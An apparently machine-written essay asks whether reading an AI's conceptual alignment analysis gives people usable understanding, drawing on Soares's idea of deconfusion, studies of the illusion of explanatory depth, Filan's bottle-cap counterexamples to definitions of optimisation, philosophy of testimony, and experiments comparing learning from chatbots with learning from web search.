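# Does Reading an AI's Conceptual Analysis Give People Real Understanding?

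## What is deconfusion, and when has a reader gained it?

AI alignment is research on making AI systems do what their designers intend, including future systems that may be more capable than their designers. Much of this work consists of experiments on existing models, but one part, conceptual alignment research, relies mainly on reasoning and argument because no experiment or proof can yet settle its questions.

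Those questions, such as what an agent is or when a piece of software counts as optimising something, sound more like philosophy than engineering. A good answer seldom tells anyone what to build. Much of its purpose is to help people think about the subject without getting confused. AI systems can now write this kind of analysis on request, and a reader may well finish it feeling less confused. Whether the reader can then do anything new is a separate question, and answering it requires some account of what the reader could have gained.

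### Soares on deconfusion

This gain is usually called deconfusion. Nate Soares explained the term in a 2018 post on the strategy of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on alignment theory. Soares ran MIRI at the time and signed the post, which its staff wrote together. Deconfusing people means enabling them to "think about a given topic without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". The word "accidentally" matters because confused people mostly don't know that they are confused.

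His first example is infinity. At ten he wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what happens if you subtract infinity from both sides of that equation. He says his thoughts on the subject were rearranged confusion, as were those of the best mathematicians of 1700. By twenty he no longer thought that way. He was still not as good a mathematician as they were, let alone as good as Georg Cantor, who worked out how to compare infinite collections in the nineteenth century, but he had learned the concepts that Cantor and others had worked hard to produce. One of them is that two collections have the same size when their members pair off one to one. This explains how 8 plus infinity can still be infinity. If you shift every item in an endless list eight places along and put eight new items in the gap, the new list still pairs off with the old one. "Infinity minus infinity" has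 no single answer, so the subtraction that worried him at ten was never a valid step.

Soares concludes from this that "deconfusion can be transferred between people". He makes the same claim about his own field. He writes that in 1998 conversations about the dangers of AI went round in circles, and people who later became serious thinkers on the topic said things like "the economy's already superintelligent". Twenty years later, a fourteen-year-old who wanted to skip all that could pick up Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and read it without a teacher.

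Soares also gives a historical example. Michael Faraday, guided by an intuition he could not formalise, discovered a wide range of electromagnetic effects, but could pass on what he knew only through hundreds of pages of laboratory notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell read Faraday's work and invented the mathematical language that expressed it in three lines, by Soares's count (textbooks usually print four equations). After that, anyone who knew the mathematics could learn the ideas accurately, and the field grew quickly. One reader, Maxwell, did gain understanding from the notebooks, but he did so by building the formalism himself.

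The same post also contains some evidence that deconfusion doesn't transfer easily to readers. Soares reports that he kept meeting "deep misunderstandings" when he talked to people who had read some of MIRI's papers and tried to infer why the institute was doing the research. He concluded that they weren't getting much out of his explanations. MIRI's best-known result is logical induction, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Soares places the value of this result in people at MIRI becoming able to write down a theory of how to do this, which none of them could do a few years earlier, rather than in the paper itself. He calls the paper "an artifact witnessing that deconfusion" and says that writing it made its authors even less confused, but he doesn't say what effect reading it has.

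In a footnote to the post, Soares observes that when people stop being confused about something, what they can now say usually sounds obviously true once someone has said it. He also apologises that his academic papers do a poor job of explaining what he had been confused about beforehand. These remarks may partly explain how a reader misses the point. The conclusion looks obvious, so the reader agrees with it, but the text doesn't explain the mistake that the conclusion should have corrected.

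He proposes to resolve the tension through distillation. He thought most of MIRI's research in 2018 was still at the stage of Faraday's journal, and he saw little point in urging it on people until someone had distilled it. This helps, since it implies that ideas will spread once they are distilled but not before. But the difficulty remains, because the logical induction paper was already formal mathematics and MIRI's readers still misunderstood its motivation, meaning which confusion it relieved. A person can check every line of a proof and still miss that. All of this is also his impression of his own readers, without a count of those who understood him and so gave him no reason to notice.

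### How much deconfusion is enough

Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher who came to see his own work as deconfusion, says that to deconfuse an idea is to break it down into ideas people already understand, with some application in mind. The application can be as broad as curiosity, and it determines how far the idea has to be broken down. Somebody who wants to prove a theorem about optimisers needs a formula, while somebody who wants two colleagues to stop misunderstanding each other may need only an agreed list of examples. Shimi grants that you should be able to write a totally deconfused concept as mathematics or a computer program, but many applications don't require going that far. If deconfusion always required equations, few readers of alignment writing would ever gain it.

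Shimi also excludes a very common kind of confusion, that of a student who hasn't yet worked through a textbook that would answer every question. He thinks this student just has more to learn, and he reserves "deconfusion" for producing the ideas that go into the textbook. Soares's story about infinity, however, is about just such a student. The disagreement is partly about how to use the word, but it matters for AI-written analysis because an AI could achieve deconfusion in Shimi's sense without making any human reader less confused. For example, it could find a better way to analyze the concept of an agent than any human has found, and every reader could still be as confused as before.

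So a test for the reader has to look at what the reader can do. In "Understanding Why" (2016), Alison Hills argues that understanding why p is true takes more than correctly believing that p is true because q. You can believe that on excellent authority and still be unable to use it. To understand, Hills argues, you need a grasp of the relationship between p and q that puts it under your control. This control consists of being able to explain why p is true, give explanations in similar cases, and conclude that p when you learn that q.

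Cantor's idea shows that a pupil can hold a belief without having Hills's abilities. Suppose a pupil reads that adding eight items to an endless list leaves its size unchanged, because the old and new lists pair off. The pupil can now repeat this, but may not be able to explain why there are as many even numbers as whole numbers (each number pairs with its double), or to conclude that there are as many fractions as whole numbers when told that the two pair off. A pupil who understands the idea will also at least ask whether a pairing exists before deciding that two infinite collections are the same size, which goes beyond Hills's abilities. A pupil who has taken away the slogan "all infinities are the same size" will apply it to the decimals, where it is false because Cantor proved that no pairing with the whole numbers can cover them all.

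"Usable understanding" will stand here for the whole bundle: the ability to restate an idea, apply it to new cases, draw consequences from it and notice where it fails, all without help. The fourth ability comes from Soares's side of the matter, since someone who can't tell when a concept has stopped working will go on accidentally talking nonsense with it. "Without help" means that a fair check is an unaided test, with the text closed and the AI switched off, and the most telling items on it are new-case questions, about cases that the explanation did not cover. (Philosophers dispute whether telling can pass such abilities on at all.)

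Soares applies a similar standard to himself. He writes that if somebody pushed him to explain what he means by "optimization", he would have to be careful to avoid spouting nonsense, and he takes that as a sign that he is still confused somewhere. Without being pushed, he might not notice this confusion.

### The feeling of having understood

People usually judge how well they understand something by how it feels. The best-known evidence that this feeling misleads comes from Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002), who called the effect the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later study of the same effect, describes their procedure. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale of understanding, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as zippers and can openers.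 For four of these, they wrote a step-by-step causal explanation. They then answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again on the same scale.

People who had thought they understood a zipper rated their understanding lower after trying to explain it. The drop was larger for causal mechanisms than for facts (capital cities), stories (the plots of films) or procedures (cooking pasta), which suggested something more specific than general overconfidence. Mills and Keil (2004), in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, likewise say that adults judge their knowledge of procedures, narratives and facts much more accurately than their explanatory knowledge.

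One proposed reason for the pattern, discussed in *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, is that people may confuse knowing what a device does with knowing how its parts produce the result. Someone who asks of a Bluetooth speaker "how does this work?" usually wants to pair a phone with it, and doesn't care about radio waves. In English the same question can also be about the mechanism, and it is easy to answer the simpler version and think you have answered the harder one. A reader of alignment theory could make the same mistake with the word "optimiser", by learning that it marks out the systems people worry about and thinking they know what makes something an optimiser.

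Later work has complicated the original finding. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, noticed that in the standard procedure people re-rate only what they have just explained. In their first experiment, 240 online participants rated their understanding of six devices, explained one and then re-rated all six. Ratings fell for the other five devices as well as the one explained. Trying to explain a zipper, for example, made people less sure that they understood helicopters. If the drop came only from discovering gaps in their knowledge of zippers, their ratings for helicopters should not have fallen.

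Their second experiment, with 327 participants, added a control group who typed out a paragraph describing a room instead of giving an explanation. Those people also lowered their ratings, by about half as much as the people who gave explanations, so some of the effect comes from being asked the same question twice. For the item a person had explained, the extra drop compared with the control group was barely statistically significant (p = .046), although this comparison uses one rating per person and the comparison for unexplained items uses five. A third experiment, with 264 participants, mixed devices with natural phenomena and political questions, such as how snow forms and how trade with China affects the average American. Ratings again fell in both groups, and fell more among people who gave explanations. Meyers and colleagues call the control group's drop very small (about a tenth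 of a standard deviation) but warn that repeated rating might account for some of the effects in the published literature.

The University of Waterloo thesis *A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding* makes the limits of the illusion even less clear. Over six preregistered experiments, people showed the illusion for familiar film plots, contrary to Rozenblit and Keil, but not for common procedures. When the mixed design included common procedures along with the other items, the illusion disappeared entirely. In a separate analysis, ChatGPT scored the quality of the explanations. The more a person had overrated the explanation they went on to give, the more their rating tended to fall, but only for the items they had explained. The thesis concludes that failing to explain something shows you the gaps in your knowledge of it and temporarily makes you feel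 less knowledgeable about most other things.

Only some of this applies to someone reading about agency or optimisation. The evidence supports the weak claim that people's sense of understanding can exceed their ability to explain, and that trying to explain tends to bring the feeling down towards the ability. It gives no reliable figure for the size of the gap, because self-ratings fall partly as an effect of rating twice. Participants were also judging things they had lived with for years, such as zippers, rather than something they had just read a clear explanation of. *Understanding, fast and shallow* notes that researchers have reported the illusion in expert adults as well as novices, and *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009), a paper in the philosophy of science, urges readers to take seriously the possibility that scientists suffer from it too. This is a reason not to assume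 that alignment researchers are exempt, though neither paper is cited here as having measured the illusion in them.

### Why a false feeling of clarity does damage

A feeling of understanding is sometimes false, and people can find out by testing themselves. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, in *The seductions of clarity* (2021), gives a reason to think that they often won't, because they use that same feeling to decide whether to test themselves.

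Nobody has time to get to the bottom of every question, so people need a quick way to estimate whether they have thought about a matter enough for now. Nguyen supposes that they rely largely on the sense of clarity, treating confusion as a signal to keep going and clarity as a signal that it's safe to stop. This habit is sensible, but the feeling of clarity can be only loosely tied to understanding, because making sure that you fully understood something would take the exhaustive inquiry that the shortcut saves you from. Anything that produces the feeling early enough will therefore end the inquiry before the flaws come into view. Nguyen compares this to a Potemkin village, where façades are enough if they persuade visitors not to try the doors.

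Some of the support comes from psychological studies, which have found that people more readily accept ideas they can process easily, even when the ease comes from a more legible typeface. According to Nguyen, Rolf Reber and Christian Unkelbach have shown that trusting this ease is a good policy when most of the ideas a person meets are true, and that it works better as the proportion of true ideas rises. Nguyen presents the larger claim as a plausible hypothesis that ties together findings from several fields, and he calls for more empirical work on it.

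Most of his cases involve someone who wants to deceive, and the main ones are political echo chambers built around conspiracy theories. But he doesn't think that intent is necessary. A superb pastry shop is a hostile environment for someone trying to eat healthily, though no one designed it to be. His second case study is official metrics, which institutions often adopt for good administrative reasons and which then feel clearer than they are. An explanation written to read smoothly could also feel clearer than it is, even if its writer didn't intend to deceive anyone.

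Nguyen's account gives two good reasons to make the test for usable understanding harder to pass. The first is that a convincing imitation of understanding feels like much more than a pleasant "a-ha". People who adopt a seductive system of thought can use it to sort new events into categories, produce explanations quickly and explain the system to others. A believer in a conspiracy theory can often restate it, apply it to this morning's news and draw consequences from it, and so would easily pass a careless version of Hills's test. But such a believer can't find the cases that the theory gets wrong, because the theory has a ready explanation for every objection. Fluent application is therefore weak evidence of understanding if nobody checks whether the applications are correct, and the test has to depend heavily on the ability to notice failure.

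The other is about which subjects are dangerous. If a theory of bridge-building is wrong, bridges fall down and everyone can see it. Moral and aesthetic questions have no such test, so a person who reasons badly about them may never find out. Conceptual questions in alignment look much more like moral and aesthetic ones, at least for now. A researcher with a defective notion of "optimiser" can write, argue and give talks for years without any visible failure. In such a subject, a counterexample is about the closest thing to a visible failure.

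### A worked case: the bottle cap

Suppose, then, that a text (an AI may have written it) explains that an optimiser is whatever makes an otherwise unlikely outcome likely. This is a compressed version of a definition that Daniel Filan, in *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (2018), set out to attack. The fuller version supposes some measure G of how much of a given result the world contains, and counts a system S as optimising G to the extent that

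$$G(\text{world with } S) \gg G(\text{world without } S),$$

where "without" covers both removing S and having it do something random instead. Filan mentions proposals of this type by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, and Caspar Oesterheld.

The definition is attractive, and a chess program fits it. Random moves rarely beat a strong opponent, but the program's moves regularly do, so the program optimises for winning. A rock lying in a field makes little difference to anything, so it doesn't count as an optimiser. A reader who has taken in this much can restate the definition in new words, repeat both examples, and perhaps add that evolution is an optimiser too. All of this sounds right, and the reader feels that a vague word has become precise.

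Now somebody points at the cap on a bottle of water. The water is far more likely to stay in the bottle with the cap on, because otherwise it would evaporate or spill. So is the cap optimising for water in the bottle?

A reader who has only the feeling of clarity can easily go wrong here in two ways. The first is to accept that caps are optimisers without noticing that the word now covers every lid and doorstop, which undermines any argument that optimisers are dangerous. The second is to deny that a cap is an optimiser because it doesn't want anything. That answer agrees with common sense, but the definition doesn't mention wanting. The reader has switched to a different meaning of the word, and will probably switch back when the discussion returns to chess. Shimi lists this unnoticed switching between meanings among his signs of confusion.

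A reader with usable understanding starts by admitting that the cap meets the definition of an optimiser, although it doesn't seem to be one. Either the definition or that judgment must be wrong. The definition measures how much a result depends on the thing being there, but not how the thing brings the result about. If this is the problem, any part that a result can't do without should cause the same trouble, however little it has to do with pursuing that result. Filan's second counterexample is such a part. If his liver were missing or behaved very differently, he would die and earn no money, so his bank balance is far higher with the liver than without it, but nobody would say that the liver is optimising his bank balance.

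The liver is the better of the two examples, and seeing why is a small test of understanding. Filan concedes that the cap is not very compelling, because a defender can add that something counts as an optimiser only when this is the simplest way to describe it, and "a rigid object of a certain shape" is a simpler description of a cap. (He is uneasy about this reply, since a clumsy system whose source code makes it easy to predict might still be an optimiser.) The reply doesn't work for the liver, because the liver is complicated and hard to describe.

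The definition also wrongly excludes some optimisers. In a later post, *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan shows this with a device from the philosophy of free will, a backup that never has to act. Imagine a chess program with a second, equally good program ready to take over if the first is missing or starts moving at random. The game ends in a win either way, so removing the first program doesn't change the result, and by the definition it isn't optimising. Yet it searches through moves exactly as it did before anyone installed the backup.

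Knowing where a definition fails lets a reader judge proposed repairs, and there are several in the comments under Filan's first post. One commenter points out that the cap and the liver were both produced by an optimiser (a designer and evolution, respectively), and suggests that the old definition really picks out things "downstream" of one. Filan replies that this would still make his liver downstream from an optimiser of his income, which isn't right. Another commenter suggests looking at the range of circumstances in which a thing succeeds: a superintelligent bottle cap with its own manufacturing arms would stay on against determined opposition, and an ordinary one wouldn't. This test handles the cap well but is less clear about the liver, which copes with quite a variety of diets and therefore with quite a variety of threats to his income. A third proposal requires an optimiser to sense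 the state it affects and to have at least two possible actions. That rules out the cap, which senses nothing, and it rules out the liver as an optimiser of income, because the liver senses blood but not income. But it counts bubbles rising through boiling water as optimisers if one says they had the "option" of going somewhere else, and the proposer accepts that the test is fuzzy there.

How much this matters depends on what the definition is used for, as Shimi would expect. Filan worried that a programmer might train a neural network to score well on some task, not realise that the network had become an optimiser with a slightly different aim, and release it. To guard against that, we would like to be able to tell whether an algorithm optimises by looking at it, before running it. A definition that compares outcomes with and without the system is badly suited to this, because finding out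 the outcomes means running the system. Filan suspects that a better definition would refer to what goes on inside the system. He can tell that gradient ascent, a standard method of improving a score in small steps, is an optimisation algorithm because he can see that each step improves the score a little. The old definition works well for somebody who only wants to know which parts of a machine its performance depends on.

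Filan had no replacement to offer. Reviewing the post later, he wrote that as far as he knew nobody had developed one, and that any value the post had lay in changing how other people think about optimisation. So a reader can be much less confused about optimisers without being able to say what an optimiser is. Some of the evidence that this happened is people reporting that they feel less confused. One commenter, for example, says that the post helped him hone his thinking. Another comment is more informative because it reports that the example was used in later work. It credits the bottle cap with helping to motivate the framing of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a well-known paper on trained systems that turn out to be optimisers themselves.

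That success means the bottle cap no longer works as a test of understanding. Anybody who has read a little alignment theory can now say that bottle caps aren't optimisers, and can say it by rote, as others recite the definition. An AI-written analysis may well include the cap, the liver and the standard replies, so its readers will be able to repeat them too. To find out what such a reader has gained, somebody would have to close the text and ask about a case it never mentioned, such as a river that keeps reaching the sea or a thermostat with a broken sensor.

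## Can understanding be passed on by telling?

When Soares says that deconfusion can pass from one person to another, he takes a side in a long dispute about testimony, the philosopher's word for learning something because someone says so. If a friend tells you that the taco truck is open, and you have no reason to distrust her, you can come to know that it's open. This is uncontroversial, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, but it's far less clear that her word alone could justify believing that the mural on the truck is beautiful. The dispute is about whether understanding passes between people as easily as facts like the truck being open. In *Understanding and Testimony*, Hazlett calls those who think it does optimists and those who think it doesn't pessimists.

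### The pessimists' argument

Linda Zagzebski wrote in 2008 that one person can't give understanding to another. She thought a good teacher can at most set up circumstances in which understanding tends to arise. Alison Hills argued for much the same view in 2009. Both think that understanding involves grasping how things are connected, which each person has to do for themselves.

The standard example comes from Duncan Pritchard. A house burns down because of faulty wiring, and someone who knows this tells a small child. The child now has a true belief about the cause but has no idea how wiring could start a fire, and so couldn't say what would have prevented this one or whether the neighbours should worry about their own wiring.

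The argument behind the example has two premises. The first is that understanding is a set of abilities, such as the ones on Hills's list. The second is that nobody can give someone else an ability by asserting something. You can believe everything your swimming teacher says and still be unable to swim because you haven't practised in the water.

Hazlett rejects the first premise and doubts one of the main reasons for the second. He thinks the abilities result from understanding and aren't what it consists of. You can explain climate change, for example, because you understand it. If so, people could still pass on understanding, and the abilities would follow, even though nobody can pass on the abilities directly. He also denies that abilities always take practice. His example is the chef Jacques Pépin's way of testing meat, which someone can use right after reading about it. When pressed,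 the muscle below your thumb feels like rare meat if your thumb is touching your index finger, medium rare if it is touching the middle finger, medium for the ring finger and well done for the little finger.

The steak example is the more useful of these replies because only it shows that telling someone something can give them one of the abilities associated with understanding. Whether those abilities make up understanding or result from it, we can ask whether a reader has them after reading an AI's analysis. But the steak is a very easy case. Hazlett also sets aside moral, aesthetic and mathematical understanding because they raise further questions, and conceptual alignment research most resembles those subjects.

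### When the hearer has the right background

Telling is enough to pass on understanding in easy cases, and Kenneth Boyd's *Testifying Understanding* (2017) explains why. In his example, two people are watching baseball when the pitcher deliberately throws four balls too wide to hit, which lets the batter walk to first base. One spectator asks why, and the other explains that this batter is very good, the next one is poor, and a runner on third base could score off a good hit. If the first spectator already knows how baseball works, making sense of these sentences is enough to see how they connect with the rest of the game, without a separate act of grasping.

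How easy something is to understand therefore depends on the listener. An experienced boxer who hears that fighting a left-hander is like fighting a right-hander, except that you counter the left, may understand at once how to do it, while a beginner would have to spar to understand it. Boyd doesn't claim that telling can pass on difficult understanding, and he accepts that an expert talking to a novice may only be able to lay the groundwork.

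Filan's chess program with a backup is a good test of this view. A philosopher who works on free will already knows cases in which a backup guarantees the result without ever acting. If she hears that the definition of an optimiser has a counterexample of that kind, she can probably construct the second chess program herself, and then a similar case about thermostats. The same sentence would mean nothing to a newcomer, who might learn only one fact about chess programs even from the full example. Boyd's view gives the right answer for both of them. The case also shows that the philosopher needed little from the sentence, since she had nearly all the understanding beforehand. This is encouraging for AI-written analysis that extends ideas its readers already use, but less so for analysis that introduces a new concept, because no reader has the background yet.

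Malfatti (2019), in *On Understanding and Testimony*, gives a fuller account of the role of the hearer's background. She thinks of a person's beliefs as a web, and says you understand something when it fits into yours. It can fail to fit in three ways: you couldn't have predicted it from what you already believe, it contradicts something you believe, or it has no connection to your other beliefs. An explanation helps when it leads you to rearrange the web so that the new item fits.

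A referee tested this account on the example that had puzzled Soares. A student learns that there are as many even numbers as whole numbers and follows the proof perfectly, but is still puzzled. The referee asked whether she might understand the fact anyway. Malfatti replies that understanding a proof is different from understanding the fact it proves, and that the more puzzled the student remains, the less she understands. This seems right, and it helps explain why MIRI's readers could follow its papers and still miss their point. The student presumably also believes that a whole is always bigger than its part, and this belief contradicts the proof's result until she stops applying it to infinite collections.

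Deconfusion usually requires this kind of change. In Boyd's examples the hearer only has to add something, but a confused person also has to give something up. Malfatti says that testimony, as philosophers usually think of it, adds to a web of beliefs and doesn't directly revise it. Talking to someone can still help by showing you that two of your beliefs conflict, why, and which to drop. But to do this the other person has to know what you believe, so Malfatti's good explainers are sensitive to what their listeners already think and adjust what they say to fit.

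Even an infallible source can fail to pass on understanding. Malfatti borrows a case from Henk de Regt and Victor Gijsbers in which an angel tells Newton in a dream that gravity is not a force but an effect of curved space-time. Newton is devout, so he believes it, but he can't do anything with the claim because he has no mathematics for curved space-time and the claim contradicts much that he has good reason to think. Similarly, if an AI had worked out what agency is and told us, we might be unable to use its answer even if we believed it.

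A false explanation can also fit with everything a person already believes. For example, a beginner hears that planets sometimes appear to move backwards across the sky because they travel on small circles whose centres travel on larger circles around the earth. She knows little astronomy, so nothing she believes conflicts with this, and her puzzlement disappears. Malfatti says that she has a sense of understanding but no real understanding. To guard against this, Malfatti suggests checking whether your beliefs keep working when you act on them, and whether they agree with what others think, especially experts. Neither check is very strong in conceptual alignment research, because there are few predictions to test and the experts disagree. If the experts all came to rely on the same few AI models, their agreement would also be weaker evidence, since it might only reflect having read the same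 explanation.

### How much of the struggle is necessary?

Brent Yorgey, then a first-year PhD student, took up a version of this argument in a 2009 blog post about monads, a notoriously hard idea in programming. (A monad is a general pattern for chaining computations that carry something extra, such as the possibility of failing.) He made up a programmer called Joe who struggles with monads for a week, writing code and working through examples, until he suddenly understands them and finds himself thinking of them as burritos. Joe decides that the burrito analogy was the key and could have saved him the week, so he writes a tutorial called "Monads are Burritos". His readers then have to get past the analogy before they can start learning about monads.

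Yorgey named this mistake the monad tutorial fallacy. Joe found the analogy only after he had fitted the details together, but he mistakes it for the cause of his insight. Yorgey (2025), in *Monads are not like burritos*, repeats that analogies and intuitions can help, but only alongside concrete examples and active engagement. F# for Fun and Profit's *Why I won't be writing a monad tutorial* likewise advises readers to write a lot of practical code, wait until they notice what the abstractions have in common, and only then write a tutorial. It recommends writing one because explaining things improves the writer's own understanding. Someone who has an AI write the tutorial gives up that benefit.

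Alignment also has explanations like the burrito analogy. "What matters is how a thing brings about its results and not how much the results depend on it" is a good summary for someone who has argued about the bottle cap, the liver and the backup program, but for anyone else it's a wise-sounding slogan. A language model hasn't struggled with the idea for a week, as Joe did, so it can't misremember how it came to understand it, but it presumably learned to write explanations partly from people like him.

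Chris Olah and Shan Carter, in *Research Debt* (2017), take nearly the opposite view of the struggle. They compare learning a research field to climbing a mountain. People expect the climb to be hard and treat it as a pilgrimage, but much of the difficulty is there only because nobody has built a staircase, meaning really good tutorials, reviews and textbooks. They write that the climb "isn't progress." The more effort an author puts into an explanation, the less its readers need, and because an idea usually has far more readers than explainers, extra work by the author can save a great deal of work overall. They add that good explanations often transform the idea rather than just polish it, which can take as much effort and deep understanding as the original discovery.

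I think these views conflict less than they seem to, because they are mostly about different kinds of struggle.

A physics student today doesn't have to decipher Faraday's notebooks, because Maxwell did that for her, but she still has to do the problem sets. Good exposition can spare a reader bad notation, dead ends and missing examples, but she probably still has to try the idea out on cases herself, which is the part Yorgey cares about. Neither side offers measurements, and Joe is fictional, so these claims rest on the considered opinion of people who explain things well.

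A very smooth explanation also carries the risk Nguyen describes. A reader who finds nothing difficult may stop inquiring early, whether the author has removed the difficulty or only hidden it.

### When the teller is a language model

Most of this debate assumes that the teller understands the subject. Malfatti (2019), in *Can Testimony Generate Understanding?*, asks whether the teller has to. Her example is Lilith, a science teacher who privately denies that humans are warming the planet. Lilith is asked to teach a seminar on climate change, so she reads the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, explains the theory well and answers her students' questions. They believe her and come to understand why temperatures are rising. On Malfatti's account, Lilith doesn't understand this herself, because she rejects the explanation.

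So a teller can produce understanding that she lacks, and a language model might do so without believing anything. But Lilith does understand the theory. She knows how its claims fit together and can use it to draw inferences and make predictions. In *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models*, DuVall (2026) argues that current models can't understand or grasp anything, though they can be powerful tools for a person's own understanding. If a model reliably handles new cases, this is hard to reconcile with an account like Hills's, since handling new cases is much of what her account requires.

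What Lilith says also comes from climate scientists. Critics of a similar example about knowledge say it shows only that the last speaker in a chain can lack the knowledge if someone earlier had it. When an AI explains Cantor's proof, there are mathematicians earlier in the chain who understood it, but when an AI proposes a new definition of agency, the reader may be the first person in a position to understand it or to find out that it makes no sense.

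Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes about AI risk, thinks it matters a great deal that no person wrote an AI's text. In *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), he argues that two identical texts can differ in value if they came from different processes of thought, because we value other people's words mostly as contact with the thinking that produced them. People who assert something imply that they believe it for good reason, will explain their terms if asked, and will keep thinking about it. They also stake some reputation on it, which lets others keep track of whom to trust on which subjects. He holds that text from the models of 2025 comes with none of this.

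Part of Benson-Tilsen's argument applies to deconfusion. People who have noticed something true often struggle to say it, and he wants to read their attempts even when they are literally wrong, because he might work out what they meant. Maxwell read Faraday in something like this way. A reader who tries to reconstruct a half-formed insight is wasting effort if there was none behind the text. Benson-Tilsen also complains that models' answers seldom include an admission of ignorance where a person's would. He says the summaries he has got from them in reproductive biology are routinely misleading, out of date, or vague in a way that still leaves the reader feeling satisfied.

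He concludes that people shouldn't share a model's text as if someone had written it. If the text contains something surprising, either you haven't investigated it and don't know enough to publish it, or you have and could write something better yourself. If nothing in it is surprising, there is little reason to publish it.

One of several commenters who objected compared two imaginary posts, a 2,000-digit number that disproves the Collatz conjecture and a collection of Vietnam veterans' accounts of human rights abuses. The conjecture says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it's even, and tripling it and adding one when it's odd. If a language model turned out to have written both posts, the commenter argued, the veterans' accounts would be worthless, but the number would be as valuable as before because anyone could check it. For the same reason,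 the value of a checkable proof doesn't depend on who wrote it.

Conceptual analysis contains both sorts of material. Filan's liver example is closer to the number, because you can compare it with the definition yourself, and it would be just as good a counterexample if a model had produced it. But an analysis also includes claims, stated or implied, that this is the distinction worth drawing, that the obvious repairs fail, and that nothing important is missing. A reader can check some of this with enough work, but most readers take it on trust, so it matters whether anyone has actually checked. Benson-Tilsen's argument is therefore weak against an AI's counterexamples but much stronger against its judgements of what is important.

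Another commenter pointed out that models do investigate. Given a hard enough task, GPT-5 wrote code, corrected itself and looked things up. Benson-Tilsen answered that he meant investigation that produces new and interesting concepts. A critic thought this stretched the word "investigation", and said that models do sometimes look for new concepts when someone pushes them hard, though they lack the drive that people have to do so. This part of the argument depends on what models could do in 2025, so it weakens as they improve.

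Two other replies limit Benson-Tilsen's argument. He would rather see the prompt than the text, but one commenter noted that a prompt alone won't reproduce text that came out of a long exchange. Another observed that most of his complaint would apply equally to a human ghostwriter, so it doesn't depend on a theory about models' minds. Benson-Tilsen himself says that even if models turn out to have minds, their text isn't the testimony of the person who posts it.

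That makes the argument less relevant to a researcher who asks a model for an analysis, since she knows where it came from and hasn't been misled. But the analysis doesn't come from a thinker with a track record, and how much that matters depends on who is right about testimony. If telling can convey understanding directly, as Boyd thinks, she is relying on the source to have connected the ideas correctly. If the pessimists are right, she has to connect them herself whoever wrote the text, and a model that supplies good examples may help her as much as a person would.

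### What questioning the model can repair

You can question a model for as long as you like, which Soares's readers couldn't do with his papers. Benson-Tilsen complains, though, that you can't question the thought behind the model's text. Hazlett says that explaining is often a dialogue in which both sides ask questions and exchange some criticism, and he faults pessimists for picturing testimony as one person asserting a sentence and another believing it.

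Dialogue helps most with the problem of fit. The student puzzled by the even numbers can tell the model that a whole must be bigger than its part, and the model can respond to that belief directly, whereas a textbook author would have to guess it. She can also ask for an example from a subject she knows, ten examples, or an exercise. A reader who suspects that "optimiser" means "thing that wants something" can ask whether it does. As long as the reader says what she thinks, this gives the model some of the sensitivity to the listener that Malfatti looks for in a good explainer.

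A beginner has to know that something is wrong before she can ask about it. If she accepts the circles within circles, she has no more questions, because everything fits. An AI could ask her questions instead, if she wanted it to and it asked the right ones.

Questioning a model also doesn't reveal how it developed the text. When a human author says which alternatives she rejected, her answer is evidence of what she tried, even though memory is unreliable. But a model can write a plausible list of rejected alternatives whether or not it considered any of them before. The list may still be useful, but the reader has to judge it as new analysis rather than as a report of earlier work. The model also doesn't necessarily learn from the reader's objections. The commenter who defended GPT-5's investigations conceded that it had learned nothing from the exchange, since nobody had updated the network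 afterwards.

A reader can also use questions to avoid the work that Yorgey thinks she needs to do. Suppose she has read about the bottle cap and wonders whether a river that keeps reaching the sea is an optimiser. If she asks straight away, she may get an excellent answer and know what to say about rivers, but she loses the chance to work out her own answer first, compare the two, and find any mistakes in her own.

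## What do people learn from reading an AI's explanation?

Whether a reader loses much by asking about the river straight away is partly an empirical question, and several teams have run controlled experiments on similar questions. In these experiments, some people learned a subject with an AI and others learned it another way. Most teams then tested everyone without the AI. The experiments covered school mathematics, history, physics and programming, so none of this evidence is about alignment concepts.

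People can learn from an AI's explanations. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (2024) describes an experiment with 274 people on four areas of mathematics. Those who read help written by ChatGPT had learning gains of 17%, compared with 1.85% for those who got no help. They also gained more than people who read hints by human tutors, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

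So an AI's explanation is probably better than nothing. But people can usually search the web, take notes on a text or work through a textbook instead, and most of the experiments compare the AI with one of these.

### Summaries, searches and notes

*Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) reports seven experiments with 10,462 participants. Melumad describes the usual procedure in PsyPost. Participants had to learn about a topic, such as growing a vegetable garden, and were randomly assigned to use either a language model like ChatGPT or links from a Google search. They could use their assigned tool however they liked. Afterwards, they wrote advice for a friend based on what they had learned.

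The people who had used a language model wrote less informative advice. In one experiment, according to infoDOCKET (2025), 1,501 other people who didn't know where the advice came from rated the advice based on language models as less helpful and less trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it. The difference remained when both groups saw the same facts, so it wasn't just because the web contains more information than a summary. Yun's explanation, in a New Mexico State University news release, is that people who search have to think of queries, compare sources and put the results together, whereas people who read a summary don't. Adding links to the summary didn't solve the problem. Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy* reports that about 800 people had a version of ChatGPT with links, but only about a quarter of them clicked on any.

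Melumad and Yun didn't test participants' knowledge, though. They judged depth from the advice and from what participants said about their own learning. Someone who writes three thin sentences about tomatoes may know more and not feel like writing it down. Participants were also paid, and as PsyPost points out, their pay didn't depend on how good the advice was. An alignment researcher who wants to know what agency is has more reason to make an effort. Marois and colleagues (2026) did give people a memory test after a web search, with or without a chatbot, and found similar scores in both groups.

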